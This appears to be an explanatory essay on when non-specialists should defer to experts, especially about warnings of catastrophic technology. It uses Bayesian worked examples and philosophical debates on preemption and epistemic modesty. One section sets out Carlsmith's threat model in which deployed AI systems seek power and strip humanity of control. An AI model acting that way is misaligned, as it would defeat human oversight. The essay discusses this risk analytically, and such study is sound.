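# Deference to Experts and Domain-Specific Scepticism about Catastrophic Technology

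## What does it mean to defer to experts, or to doubt a particular claim of theirs?

Deferring to experts means believing something, or becoming more confident of it, because an expert says so. Nearly everyone does this for medicine, engineering and most of science, since nobody has time to learn every field. Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge and justified belief, ask when deference is reasonable. The question gets harder when specialists warn that a technology has catastrophic potential, meaning that it could cause death or damage on a national or global scale, up to human extinction. Physicists argued about atomic energy in the 1930s, as people now argue about artificial intelligence. Most people who hear such a warning cannot check it, but they still have to decide how much to believe it.

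### Experts, non-specialists and deference

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, defines an expert as someone who knows far more true things about a field than most people do and can use that knowledge to answer new questions in it. A purely comparative test would be too broad, because someone who avoids a few of the false beliefs that nearly everyone holds about a subject is still not an expert. Grundmann, in a chapter also titled *Experts*, gives the example of the phrenologist Franz Gall. However well Gall knew his system, he could not be an expert in judging personality from the shape of a skull, because nobody can do that competently. The definition still allows experts to make honest mistakes. Newton was wrong about a good deal, but Ballantyne (2019), in *Epistemic Trespassing*, counts him as an expert on the physics of his day because he had enough of the relevant evidence and the skill to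 weigh it.

None of this helps much with identifying an expert. Public standing is easy to see, but Worsnip, in *Deference to Experts*, points out that people can acquire it while misinformed or biased. The listener wants reliability, but checking it taksome independent way of knowing whether the expert's past statements were true, which someone who needs an expert tends to lack. As a compromise, Worsnip suggests treating someone with the public standing of an expert as an expert unless there are strong positive reasons to think them unreliable. That seems about right as a starting point, though it is still difficult to decide what counts as such a reason.

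A non-specialist is someone who cannot assess the technical evidence for the claim at hand. The label depends on the claim, so a heart surgeon is a non-specialist about whether a dam will hold. A non-specialist need not be totally ignorant of the subject. An expert's argument can contain both what Goldman calls esoteric statements, whose truth outsiders cannot judge from their own knowledge, and exoteric ones, which they may be able to check.

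A person can defer to an expert without fully accepting the expert's claim. Someone who raises their estimate of an accident's probability from 1% to 5% after hearing an engineer has deferred by a modest amount. Some early writers described deference as believing without evidence, but Worsnip follows more recent work in treating a reliable person's assertion as itself evidence. Deference differs from being persuaded by an argument. If the engineer explains a calculation and the listener can follow and check every line, the listener's belief now rests on the calculation. Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010), in *Epistemic Vigilance*, make the same distinction between accepting a statement because of who makes it and accepting it because it is sound.

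### Two ways to doubt a particular claim

Domain-specific scepticism means doubting a particular expert claim for reasons specific to that field or question, while still trusting experts in general. Sperber and colleagues say that people monitor both the source of a message ("who to believe") and its content ("what to believe"). Domain-specific scepticism divides in roughly the same way, into doubts about the experts making a claim and doubts about the claim itself.

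Scope doubt is doubt about whether the speaker's expertise covers the claim. For example, a patient might accept a dentist's judgement that a molar needs a filling, but not the same dentist's prediction that house prices will fall by spring. The patient has no reason to sell their house because of the prediction, even if they think the dentist is intelligent and honest, since expertise in dentistry doesn't extend to house prices.

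Content doubt is based on a weak step in the expert's argument itself. Suppose a mechanic blames a rattle on a worn air-conditioning compressor, but the car has no air conditioning. Diagnosing rattles is the mechanic's job, and the owner may know nothing about engines, but the owner can tell without expertise that one premise is false.

Teeth and house prices are obviously separate subjects. Ballantyne's example of Linus Pauling is closer to the cases that cause trouble. Pauling won one Nobel Prize for chemistry and another for his activism against atomic weapons, and later claimed that very large doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure the common cold. Because vitamin C is a chemical, a listener could easily have supposed that a great chemist was competent to judge its medical effects. Medical researchers tested the claims and did not find the effects.

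A good scope doubt removes a reason to believe a claim without giving a reason to think it false, so house prices may well fall. A content doubt can undermine a claim more, but only if the doubter can judge the step in question. Grundmann observes that lay people often find true scientific theories completely counterintuitive, so thinking that a claim sounds absurd is not enough for a content doubt. The opposite mistake, being swayed by an argument one cannot assess, is just as easy to make. PERITIA's *Watch Dan Sperber on Trust versus Argument*, a page from a research project on trust in expertise, summarises Sperber's view that such arguments may still impress or intimidate an audience.

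One can also doubt an expert's motives. Sperber and colleagues imagine Joan, who can generally be trusted about Japanese prints, but less so when she is selling one. What she says about that print is still within her expertise, and her reasons may be sound.

### A claim of catastrophe is a chain

"This technology will devastate a country" sounds like one claim. It contains at least five: the thing is physically possible; someone will build it; it will do great harm unless something stops it; the safeguards will fail; and all this will happen by some date. Each link presupposes the ones before it, so the probability of the whole is a product:

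$$P(\text{catastrophe by the date}) = P(\text{possible}) \times P(\text{built} \mid \text{possible}) \times P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{built}) \times P(\text{safeguards fail} \mid \text{harmful}) \times P(\text{by the date} \mid \text{all of these})$$

The vertical bar means "given that", and each condition includes all the earlier links.

A physicist can assess whether a dangerous technology is possible. Whether anyone builds it depends on money, rivalry and governments, which an economist or a historian may understand better than the physicist does. An epidemiologist might be the right person to estimate the size of the harm. Assessing safeguards requires a safety engineer, and probably also someone who knows how the regulator behaves in practice. Predicting dates is a forecasting problem that doesn't belong to any single field.

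Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, set out a warning about AI in this form while working at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The argument has six premises, each conditional on those before it, and a deadline of 2070:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand what power would do for them.
2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
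3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that look attractive enough to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems do seek power, and cause damage on the order of a trillion dollars or more.
5. This grows until more or less all of humanity has permanently lost control.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

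Carlsmith assigned rough credences (degrees of belief, stated as probabilities) to the premises and arrived at about 5%, which he raised to more than 10% in May 2022. Computer science bears most directly on the first and third premises. The second is largely about economics and politics, and the sixth is partly about what is valuable.

Ballantyne calls questions of this sort "hybridized questions", meaning that answering them takes evidence or skills from two or more fields. One of his examples is what caused the extinction event at the end of the Cretaceous, which palaeontologists, geologists, climatologists and oceanographers all study. In his terms, an expert who answers such a question confidently from inside one field is trespassing, unless there is some special defence. One way to avoid trespassing is to speak conditionally, saying what would follow if the other field established a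 particular claim. A physicist can say that a device of a certain design would explode if somebody built it, and claim nothing further. So it is worth asking of any warning which steps in the argument the speaker is vouching for and which the speaker has taken from other fields.

A listener can defer fully to a physicist on a question of physics and still think a catastrophe unlikely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the listener gives a 20% chance that a technology is physically possible, 50% that it will be built, 50% that it will be harmful, 50% that safeguards will fail, and 40% that this will all happen by the predicted date. If each estimate assumes the earlier ones hold, the chance of catastrophe is their product, 1%. If the physicist then convinces the listener that the technology is certainly possible, the first figure rises to 100% and the chance of catastrophe rises to 5%.

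Content doubt also works link by link. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) argues that the leading mathematical results meant to show that artificial agents are likely to seek power face five challenges. If Thorstad is right, one link loses one of its supports, but it may still hold for other reasons.

Splitting a disaster scenario into more steps tends to lower the product of their probabilities, because people hesitate to give any step a probability as high as 99%. Ten steps at 90% each come to only 35%. The product also covers only one route to disaster. Carlsmith says plainly that there are many other ways to worry about AI, and a low probability for one route doesn't limit how likely the others are.

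### Possibility, credence and action

People who issue warnings may want different things from their audience. An engineer who inspects an ageing dam might say that it could fail, that it has a 2% chance of failing this winter, or that the town should drain the reservoir.

Accepting the first statement means believing that a danger is possible, which her training qualifies her to judge. But this is a weak claim, since even a danger with one chance in a billion is possible. The 2% is a credence that draws on storm frequencies, which a hydrologist may know better. Draining the reservoir is an action, and whether to take it depends on what the water is worth to the farmers downstream and how much risk the town is willing to live with, neither of which her knowledge of concrete settles.

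Sperber and colleagues draw this last distinction when they note that someone who asserts a thing typically claims authority about the facts, while someone who makes a request claims practical or moral authority. In Worsnip's example, an epidemiologist knows how the COVID-19 virus spreads but has no special expertise on how to weigh the risk of infection against the harm of isolation or disrupted schooling. A person can consistently defer to the epidemiologist about the spread and disagree about closing schools. Carlsmith keeps to the factual question, offering a credence and leaving aside which interventions might lower the risk.

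### How far one warning should move a credence

Bayes' rule gives the size of the shift. In words: the credence in a danger after hearing a warning equals the chance of a true warning, divided by the chance of any warning at all, true or false. With D for "the danger is real" and W for "an expert warns of it":

$$P(D \mid W) = \frac{P(W \mid D)\,P(D)}{P(W \mid D)\,P(D) + P(W \mid \text{not } D)\,P(\text{not } D)}$$

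P(D) is the prior, the credence held before the warning. A sensible prior often starts from a base rate, which is how often something happens in similar cases. P(W | D) is the hit rate, how often experts warn when the danger is real. P(W | not D) is the false-alarm rate, how often they warn when it is not.

In this example, with invented numbers, 1% of technologies are dangerous (the prior), and experts warn about 80% of the dangerous ones (the hit rate) and 10% of the harmless ones (the false-alarm rate). Of 1,000 technologies, 10 are dangerous and 990 are harmless. Experts warn about 8 of the dangerous ones and 99 of the harmless ones, so 8 of their 107 warnings, or about 7.5%, are right. One warning therefore raises the listener's credence from 1% to about 7.5%, more than seven times what it was, but the danger is still probably not real.

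A false-alarm rate of 10% is easy to misread as "one warning in ten is false". In this example more than nine warnings in ten are false, because harmless technologies are so much more common than dangerous ones. The answer is very sensitive to this rate:

| False-alarm rate | Credence after one warning (prior 1%, hit rate 80%) |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1.0% |
| 50% | 1.6% |
| 20% | 3.9% |
| 10% | 7.5% |
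| 5% | 13.9% |
| 1% | 44.7% |
| 0.1% | 89.0% |

In the top row, the experts warn as often when there is no danger as when there is, so their warning carries no information. Vervet and rhesus monkeys seem to make a similar calculation. Sperber and colleagues cite experiments in which the animals did not act on alarm calls from an individual that had given a run of false ones. Improving the hit rate raises the credence much less than reducing false alarms does. If the experts never missed a real danger but their false-alarm rate stayed at 10%, a warning would raise the credence only to 9.2%.

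The listener's prior matters as much as the expert's reliability. After the same warning, a listener who starts at 10% rather than 1% ends up at 47% rather than 7.5%. Two people can therefore agree on how reliable the expert is and still reach very different conclusions, without either being unreasonable about expertise. If the experts have looked into the risk and give no warning, a listener who starts at 1% should drop to about 0.2%. Further warnings would change a listener's credence again, by an amount that depends on how independently the experts reached their views. Whether 7.5% is enough to act on depends on what is at stake and what the precautions cost.

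### Why catastrophe is a hard case for trust

The calculation assumes that the hit rate and the false-alarm rate are known. For weather forecasters, both can be counted from past forecasts. Grundmann explains that such track records are useful to outsiders because anyone can check an astronomer's prediction that a comet will be visible on a certain night, even though only an astronomer could have made it. He thinks the method has tight limits, because many fields do not make predictions of this kind, and because scientists often confirm the ones they do make in laboratories, with results that lay people cannot interpret.

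Catastrophe falls outside those limits almost by definition. The event has usually never happened, so nobody has a record of predicting it, and any measure of experts' accuracy has to come from more or less similar cases. There could never be a record of predicting human extinction, because nobody would survive to keep it.

History has plenty of warnings after which nothing happened, but it is hard to tell how many were false alarms. Some concern dates that have not arrived, and others may have prompted precautions that prevented the harm. Someone who gives a disaster a 5% chance is also not mistaken just because it doesn't occur, since they thought that outcome was more likely. Carlsmith chose 2070 as the date for his warning partly so that he and many of his readers could expect to live to see his claims confirmed or falsified. This makes the warning unusually easy to check, but the check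 will come too late for someone who has to decide what to believe decades earlier.

Claims about single links are easier to check than claims about the whole chain. Physicists have often said whether some effect was possible and found out within a few years whether they were right, and engineers keep failure statistics for valves and backup generators. A non-specialist can have good grounds for trusting a speaker on one link and almost none for trusting the same speaker on the next. Even a good record on what is physically possible does not by itself support a physicist's credence in the whole chain.

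## How much should an expert's word count against your own judgement?

Suppose a listener has good reason to trust an engineer on one step in the argument behind a warning, but still finds the engineer's claim hard to believe. The engineer's opinion is much better informed than the listener's. Philosophers disagree about whether the listener should give their own opinion a little weight or none.

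### Replacing one's own reasons

Preemption is the view that an expert's judgement should replace the listener's own reasons on the question, so that those reasons count for nothing. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski adapted this idea from Joseph Raz's account of political authority, and Lackey sets out both in *Experts and Peer Disagreement* in order to criticise them. Zagzebski compares preemption to stopping at a red light. A driver in a hurry who accepts the law's authority stops because the light is red. The driver still knows about the hurry and the price of a ticket, but leaves both out of the decision.

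Raz's main argument is about accuracy. Suppose an inspector and a householder each judge whether 100 boilers are safe. The inspector is right 90% of the time and the householder 60%, and their mistakes are independent. They will both be right on 54 boilers and both wrong on 4. They will disagree on the other 42, and the inspector will be right on 36 of those.

| What the householder does | Correct judgements out of 100 |
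|---|---|
| Always trusts their own view | 60 |
| Overrules the inspector in half of their disagreements | 75 |
| Overrules the inspector in a third of their disagreements | 80 |
| Always follows the inspector | 90 |

The two middle rows are based on the assumption that the householder is no more likely to be right when feeling stubborn, which makes each overruling six times as likely to introduce a mistake as to correct one. Giving the inspector's view more weight helps, but the householder reaches 90% only by never overruling the inspector.

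Zagzebski also cites experiments in which a green light flashes 75% of the time and a red one the rest. People trying to predict the next flash say "green" about 75% of the time, while rats choose green every time. The rats are right 75% of the time. If the people's guesses are unrelated to the actual order, they would be right only 62.5% of the time.

Lackey replies that the householder need not replace their own judgement with the inspector's. They could treat the inspector's word as evidence so strong that it always outweighs their own judgement, and would still get 90 boilers right. This seems correct, because the arithmetic supports giving the inspector's word very heavy weight but gives no reason to prefer replacement.

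Weighing both views even has a small advantage when the householder wants a credence rather than a yes or no. When the two agree, they are right 54 times out of 58, or 93%. When they disagree, the inspector is right 86% of the time. A householder who ignores their own view has to use 90% in both cases. Using the better figures reduces the average squared error of the credences only slightly, from 0.090 to 0.089, and there is no gain if the householder is only reacting to something the inspector has already taken into account.

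### Outrageous claims and closed communities

Lackey imagines regarding her pastor as an authority on morals and then hearing him say that women are morally inferior to men. If his word replaces her other reasons, she should believe him, despite everything she knows about men and women. Zagzebski answers a similar worry with the example of a physician who tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour for life. The patient is more confident that nobody should take that many pills than that the physician is a good guide, so the physician stops being an authority. Lackey points out that comparing the advice with what the patient already knows is just weighing evidence. If the patient had set those other beliefs aside, it is hard to see why the advice would have seemed wrong.

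Zagzebski holds that a person is justified in deferring to an authority if, after thinking as carefully and honestly as they can, they conclude that the authority is more likely than they are to reach the truth. Someone raised among white supremacists could meet that condition, because the beliefs they would use to check their leaders came from the same community. The condition is easier to meet in a more closed community. Lackey adds that cult followers who eventually leave have little other evidence to rely on, since they had no reason to collect any while they deferred.

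Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, restates these objections and a less dramatic one that probably matters more often, which is that a good expert can lack a fact the listener has. For example, a patient may know about a drug allergy that is missing from the hospital's records.

Preemptionists can concede some of this and keep most of their view. Worsnip observes that the outrageous-claim objection works best against a lone expert. It is hard to imagine nearly every expert in a field agreeing on something absurd, and if they did, a listener might still do better to believe them. Below some level of competence, a person's own reading of the evidence only adds noise, so someone without the training to interpret climate data can rationally leave their own interpretation out. And since people tend to overrate their own judgement, someone who intends to give it a little weight may give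 it a lot.

### The expert as adviser

The main rival to preemption is the total-evidence view, on which an expert's judgement is strong evidence to weigh with everything else one knows. One way to do this is to update a credence by Bayes' rule. On Lange's version, people should defer by default, but withhold or reconsider deference if the question lies outside the authority's domain, if there are signs of bias or repeated error, if a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or if they have evidence that the authority plausibly did not consider. In ordinary cases, someone following these rules would behave much like a preemptionist, which suggests that the two camps disagree mostly about the exceptions.

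It is less clear how good people are at spotting exceptions. Lackey argues that following the authority except when one is certain it is wrong would beat always following it. Suppose the inspector passes a boiler that is pouring water onto the floor. A householder who overrules only that verdict raises the number of correct verdicts from 90 to 91. But if the householder feels equally certain about ten boilers, and the inspector is wrong about only one of them, overruling all ten lowers the number to 82. The exception helps only if the expert is wrong in more than half of the cases where the listener feels certain.

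Lackey wants listeners to treat every expert as an adviser, as jurors do when they hear expert witnesses from both sides and then reach their own verdict. An adviser must be able to answer questions. In one of Lackey's examples, an oncologist tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer only because a competent colleague told her so in a hurried conversation. The diagnosis is correct, but she could not explain any detail of the scans. Lackey thinks she should not have flatly asserted the diagnosis as an expert. Someone who passes on a colleague's warning about a technology may be in the same position, and a listener can find out by asking for the reasons behind the warning.

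According to Lackey, good advisers are also easier to identify than reliable authorities, because an outsider can often tell who explains things well and listens to objections. But this is of limited help, since a clear explanation can be wrong, and we shouldn't expect the inspector with the best manner to be the one who is right about 90 boilers.

### Is it worth studying the arguments?

In *Is Critical Thinking Epistemically Responsible?*, Huemer (2005) asks whether an ordinary person who wants the truth about a disputed public issue should examine the arguments at all. They could adopt the view that most experts hold, suspend judgement, or assess the evidence for themselves without considering who believes what. Teachers usually recommend the last option, which Huemer thinks is usually the worst. If you can use only one of two measuring devices, and one is 80% accurate and the other 60%,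 you should use the first, even if the second is your own eyes.

When the experts agree, a person who studies the question and reaches the same conclusion is no more accurate than if they had deferred. If the person disagrees with the experts, they are more likely to be wrong than the experts are. If they can't decide, they have probably missed a true belief that they could have had by deferring. When the experts are divided, Huemer recommends suspending judgement, because an amateur probably can't settle a question that specialists haven't.

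He supports this with the example of an undergraduate who has passed a critical thinking course, studies a difficult problem in ethics and reports an answer. Few professors would adopt that answer on the student's word. But if the student's critical thinking isn't reliable enough to convince the professor, it is odd to tell the student to rely on it.

Huemer argues against the compromise of consulting the experts and then adding one's own assessment. He accepts that an ideal reasoner would generally expect to benefit from extra information. But he argues that a real person's assessment deserves less weight than one typical expert's, and that people are tempted to give it more, so the risk of overweighting it outweighs the small gain from including it. He allows exceptions for personal decisions that no expert has discussed, and for questions where the experts' bias has kept them from seriously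 weighing the evidence. In the second case, the listener needs some reason to think that ordinary people are less biased than the experts.

Vaidya, in *Epistemic Responsibility and Critical Thinking*, objects that Huemer values critical thinking only for its reliability, and proposes instead that its value lies in forming and using a "critical identity". That may be a good reason to teach it, but it doesn't make anyone's opinion about a reactor more accurate. A stronger objection is that following experts sensibly already takes critical thinking, because someone has to work out who the experts on the question are and whether they really agree.

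Huemer's advice to suspend belief when experts are divided also works badly for warnings. If 30 out of 100 dam engineers expect a collapse, the people downstream can suspend belief about whether it will happen, but they would be foolish to ignore the split when judging the odds.

### Epistemic modesty and its critics

Gregory Lewis, a former doctor who has researched biological catastrophes, similarly argues in *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017) that a person's credence should follow an idealised consensus of experts, and that their own conviction should count no more than that of any other equally capable person. The consensus is idealised in that the person uses the spread of expert opinion, corrected for known biases, to estimate what a perfectly informed and unbiased observer would think.

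Lewis starts with two people who are equally good at identifying trees. After a full discussion, Adam gives an 80% chance that a tree is an oak and Beatrice gives 40%. An outsider who knew only this would settle on about 60%, and Lewis thinks that Adam and Beatrice should do the same. If Adam raises the joint figure because he finds the leaf shapes convincing, he counts them twice, since he already used them to reach 80%. When one person is a real expert and the other is not, there is no reason to average their views, because the non-expert's view adds practically nothing, just as a sundial adds practically nothing to the reading from an atomic clock.

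On this view, having studied the arguments yourself changes very little about how much you should defer to experts. Lewis considers someone who has read macroeconomics for a few months and become confident in one school. Nobody else would change their mind about economics because a stranger had done this, and Lewis sees no reason to treat your own case differently. He is particularly suspicious of seemingly decisive arguments that every specialist already knows. When a poll asked 38 American economists about the effect of minimum wages on low-skilled employment, they were fairly evenly divided, though they had presumably all taken the kind of introductory course that can seem to prove minimum wages destroy jobs. On this view, someone with a new argument should publish it and see whether the experts change their minds.

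Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI, argues against modesty in *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017). *Against Shooting Yourself in the Foot* summarises the book as arguing that institutions sometimes miss good ideas that are easy to find, so people should look at the incentives in each case and distrust general maxims about how far to trust experts. An outsider has little hope of finding an underpriced share in a busy market, because anyone who noticed the mistake could make money by correcting it. But someone who knows better than a hospital's doctors can't make a fortune by correcting them. This shows only that experts could be missing something. Bayesian Investor, whose 2017 review of the book mostly describes its case against modesty, says that people who claim to spot such failures need decent evidence that they are above average.

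Some of the disagreement comes from confusing two claims. *Against Modesty's Bailey* separates the weak claim that other people's opinions are evidence, which hardly anyone denies, from the strong claim that one should not depart far from expert opinion without specific information that the experts lack. Lewis defends something close to the strong claim.

Lewis and Oliver Habryka debated this question at a 2018 conference on effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. They used the example of a friend who searches online for a while and concludes that Iraq has no chemical weapons. Habryka would give a near-stranger who said this perhaps a 20 or 30% chance of being right, but would take a friend with good methods much more seriously. He would dismiss someone who claimed to have overturned an established result in mathematics, because mathematicians have reliable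 methods, but he knew of no large group of experts with a similar record in international politics. He also thought it important that he could see how his friend reasoned, while he could see only the conclusions of most professors.

Lewis answered that two hours of searching should count for almost nothing, whether you do it yourself or hear about it from someone else. The professors have reasons too, even if you haven't heard them. If some people do reason better than the specialists, they should be able to show a record of being right, and he rarely saw one.

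Iraq is a convenient example for Habryka because we now know that the intelligence agencies were wrong. Lewis points out that a fair count would include all the forgotten mavericks. Even the contrarians he rates highly seem to him to do better than chance but still be wrong more often than right. Habryka's point about methods still has some force, because a listener who sees careful reasoning learns more than just that another person holds an opinion. But when the subject is a catastrophe that has never happened, neither side has a track record that would settle whose reasoning to trust.

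Lewis himself raises a harder case from the early 1940s. Someone asking then whether explosives could become many orders of magnitude more powerful would probably have heard "no" from experts on explosives and "yes" from the physicists of the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb. To defer correctly, the person had to recognise that the question was about physics. Lewis suggests looking at whether members of one group changed their minds after talking to the other, or at what a third party with access to both decided. The American government sided with the physicists, but it did so in secret, so its decision would not have helped an ordinary person in 1942.

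### What happens when everyone defers

Deference can be sensible for each person and still make the group less accurate. Suppose Adam's estimate is 80%, and Beatrice moves hers from 40% to 60% out of respect for him but announces only the new figure. Charlie, whose own estimate is 40%, averages the three and gets 60%. The average of their original estimates is 53%. Charlie's is higher because it counts part of Adam's opinion twice, which Charlie has no way of knowing.

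With warnings, the error can be much larger. In the earlier Bayes' rule example, one warning raised a credence from 1% to 7.5%. Three independent warnings would raise it to 84%, but if the second and third experts are only repeating the first, it should stay at 7.5%. Experts usually do some checking before they repeat a claim, so the right credence will often lie between those figures, but a listener who sees three signatures on a letter can't tell where.

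A reader's comment on *In defence of epistemic modesty* describes unpublished simulations of a crowd guessing a cow's weight. People guess in turn, and each announces a mixture of their own estimate and the average so far. The more they defer, the more slowly the crowd approaches the true weight. One can check this with a little algebra. If everyone after the first person mixes 90% of the average so far with 10% of their own estimate, then after 100 people the first person's estimate still makes up about 66% of the crowd's average. That average is typically off by about two thirds of one person's error, compared with a tenth for 100 independent guesses. Each later person still does better than they would have done alone, so the crowd's loss of accuracy is easy to miss.

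Lewis's remedy is to keep two credences: how likely a claim seems "by my lights", and how likely it seems after taking other people's views into account. He thinks people should usually announce the first, so that others can combine it with their own, and use the second to make decisions. He quotes the economist Scott Sumner, who argues for his own theories in public but thinks he should carry out the consensus policy if he were made dictator. Keeping both credences also lets people investigate ideas that are probably wrong, which is necessary for finding the experts' mistakes.

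### What a careful outsider can check

Lewis offers a weaker form of modesty that suits warnings better than the strong form. The listener works out how the steps of an argument fit together, but defers to experts on how likely each step is. His example is space travel, where astronomers and rocket scientists could agree on the acceleration a spacecraft needed, but only the rocket scientists could judge whether anyone could produce it. A listener who had laid out the steps would have known to ask the rocket scientists.

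For a claim of catastrophe, the division of labour might look like this:

| Link | What an outsider can often check | What usually takes an expert |
|---|---|---|
| The technology is possible | Whether anyone has published a measurement, or only a conjecture | Whether the measurement and the calculation are sound |
| Someone will build it | Public budgets, stated plans and rival projects | Whether the builders can overcome the technical obstacles |
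| It will do great harm | Whether the estimate assumes that nobody evacuates or adapts | The blast, the dose or the rate of spread |
| Safeguards will fail | Whether the safeguards exist, and who has inspected them | Whether one fault could disable several at once |
| It will happen by a given date | Whether the forecaster has moved the date before | How long the remaining technical work should take |

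Outsiders can often contribute most by checking how the steps of an argument fit together. Suppose an engineer gives a dam a 2% chance of failing if a very large storm arrives, and a newspaper reports a 2% chance of failure this winter. If such a storm has a 10% chance of arriving this winter, the risk from that cause is only 0.2%. A reader can catch the mistake without knowing anything about concrete. They can also notice when "could" in one paragraph becomes "will" in the next, or when the evidence for a step is another person's opinion.

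Outsiders will find it much harder to know what a summary has left out. A step that looks wrong may have a fix that every specialist knows, as the minimum-wage example suggests. Lewis describes a test suggested by Pablo Stafforini, in which someone who thinks they have found a flaw bets a doubter that an expert will change their mind after reading the argument. The loser pays the expert for their time. This should work well enough for a disputed calculation, but for a disputed date the two would first have to agree on which kind of expert to pay.

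## How can a non-specialist choose between experts who disagree?

Suppose two engineers speak at a town meeting about the dam upstream. One expects it to fail within ten years, and the other thinks it will last a century. Telling the townspeople to defer to experts doesn't help, since believing either engineer means rejecting the other. Goldman calls this the novice/2-expert problem. A listener who doesn't trust their own opinion about dams, if they have one, has to decide which of two apparent experts deserves more trust. The puzzle goes back to Plato's *Charmides*, where Socrates asks whether anyone can tell a real doctor from a pretender.

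A third engineer could check what the two speakers said against what she knows about dams. The townspeople can't, but Goldman thinks they may be like jurors, who did not see the crime but can find out whether a witness was there and has good eyesight. He lists five kinds of evidence they might use to judge the experts: the arguments each side gives, agreement from other experts, appraisals and credentials, interests and biases, and track records.

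### Judging a debate you can't follow

Most of the townspeople can't check a calculation about seepage, but they can see how the engineers respond to each other. Suppose the worried engineer answers every point the calm one raises, but the calm one answers none of hers. Goldman calls this dialectical superiority and treats it as a sign, though not a conclusive one, that the worried engineer knows more. Listeners can infer from her performance that she probably does, without judging whether any of her answers is correct.

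People can rehearse a debate performance, and Goldman concedes that quick, smooth replies may only show good coaching. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, expects a well-prepared debater to outshine a genuine expert every time, unless the expert is also a skilled debater. That is probably too strong, but an audience that can't assess a rebuttal will struggle to tell a good one from one that only sounds good. The problem is worse when the debate is about a catastrophe that has never happened, because an honest expert will often have to answer "nobody knows" and will seem to be losing.

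### How much does a second warning add?

A non-specialist can count experts more easily than judge a debate between them. If nine out of ten dam engineers agreed with the worried engineer, most people would too, but whether they should agree depends on how the nine reached their view.

In the earlier Bayes' rule example, one warning raised the listener's credence from 1% to 7.5%, because only 8 of the first expert's 107 warnings were right. If a second expert with the same hit and false-alarm rates examines those 107 technologies independently and makes unrelated mistakes, she will warn about 6.4 of the 8 dangerous ones and 9.9 of the 99 harmless ones, on average. A second warning then raises the credence to 6.4 out of 16.3, or about 39%. If she copies the first expert, she will warn about all 107, and the credence stays at 7.5%.

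| What the listener hears (prior 1%, hit rate 80%, false-alarm rate 10%) | Credence |
|---|---|
| One warning | 7.5% |
| Two warnings, the second copied | 7.5% |
| Two warnings, from a second expert who copies half the time | 11.7% |
| Two independent warnings | 39.3% |
| One warning and one independent "no danger" | 1.8% |
| Two independent warnings and one independent "no danger" | 12.6% |

An expert who copies half the time is worth much less than half as much as an independent one, because she repeats half of the first expert's false alarms without checking them and also raises her own. In the table, one warning and one all-clear leave the credence slightly above where it started, because at these rates a warning is somewhat stronger evidence than an all-clear.

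Counting experts can even shift a non-specialist's credence in the wrong direction. Suppose ten experts warn of a danger, but nine of them copied the warning from the tenth, and two others independently find no danger. Credence in the danger should then be about 0.4%, which is lower than before anyone spoke.

Goldman proves the general point with the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the danger is real than if it is not. With W₁ and W₂ for the two warnings and D for "the danger is real", the ratio for both warnings together is a product:

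$$\frac{P(W_1, W_2 \mid D)}{P(W_1, W_2 \mid \text{not } D)} = \frac{P(W_1 \mid D)}{P(W_1 \mid \text{not } D)} \times \frac{P(W_2 \mid W_1, D)}{P(W_2 \mid W_1, \text{not } D)}$$

In the example, the first factor is 0.8/0.1, or 8. If the first person is a guru and the second is a disciple who believes whatever the guru believes, the disciple is certain to agree whether or not the danger is real, so the second factor is 1/1 and changes nothing. A less devoted disciple, who repeats 40% of the guru's warnings but is no more likely to repeat the true ones than the false ones, gives 0.4/0.4, which is also 1. The second person adds support only if they are more likely to agree when the first is right than when the first is wrong.

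Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, replies that non-independent opinions can still add weight, and gives a qualified defence of going by the number of experts on each side. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, explain his example of a weather forecaster. Suppose many sensible people believe a forecaster who says tomorrow will be cold, because they know how her past forecasts turned out. None of them could make a forecast, but they may be good judges of forecasters, so their agreement carries some weight. Alexandra (2014), in *What to Believe Now*, a review of Coady's later book of that name, finds the argument persuasive for climate science. Even if most climate scientists rely on a few colleagues for their belief that humans are warming the planet, they are well placed to know which colleagues to rely on.

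Goldman's algebra is correct, but Coady points out that the listener may be unsure about the first expert. Suppose the listener thinks the first expert is equally likely to have the usual hit and false-alarm rates or to be a crank who warns about half of all technologies, dangerous or not. Her warning then raises the credence only from 1% to 2.1%. If someone who never follows cranks repeats the warning, the listener can rule out the crank, and the credence rises to 7.5%. The copied warning therefore adds some evidence, but a thousand more followers of this kind couldn't raise the credence any further, because they can only vouch for the same expert. A second expert who did her own work would raise it from 7.5% to 39%.

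A listener who wants to know whether experts did their own work can look for two ways of being at least partly independent, which Goldman describes. A second expert can bypass the first entirely, for example by running a separate experiment, or can listen to the first expert's reasons and look hard for objections before agreeing. Experts who rely partly on a shared source can still add support to each other's view. Alves and Posselt, following Lackey, describe two specialists who both come to believe something by reading the same new book. Each has used their own knowledge to assess it, so together they count for more than one of them would.

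Experts can also share a mistake without copying each other. Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, distinguishes deciding autonomously from having different perspectives, and argues that both make a mistaken consensus less likely. Two engineers who have never met may have learned the same flawed formula from the same textbook. Goldman makes a similar point against the philosopher John Pollock, who suggested that we may assume independence until we have evidence against it. Very often the same third person has influenced people in one field, and an outsider should expect this. Shared influences should be a particular worry with unprecedented dangers, because everybody may have to use the same data set or model.

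Levy thinks that lay people can't make these judgements at all. Scientists must constantly rely on each other. A biologist who has no special knowledge of evolutionary theory still accepts it, partly on trust, and doubts results that conflict with it. The healthy amount of reliance varies between fields, and Levy argues that only someone inside a field can tell when it has gone too far. People who reject the consensus on climate change know this, so they tend to admit that they are outnumbered and accuse the majority of groupthink. Answering that accusation takes work, but a listener can at least find out whether different groups collected their own measurements.

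### Credentials and reputations

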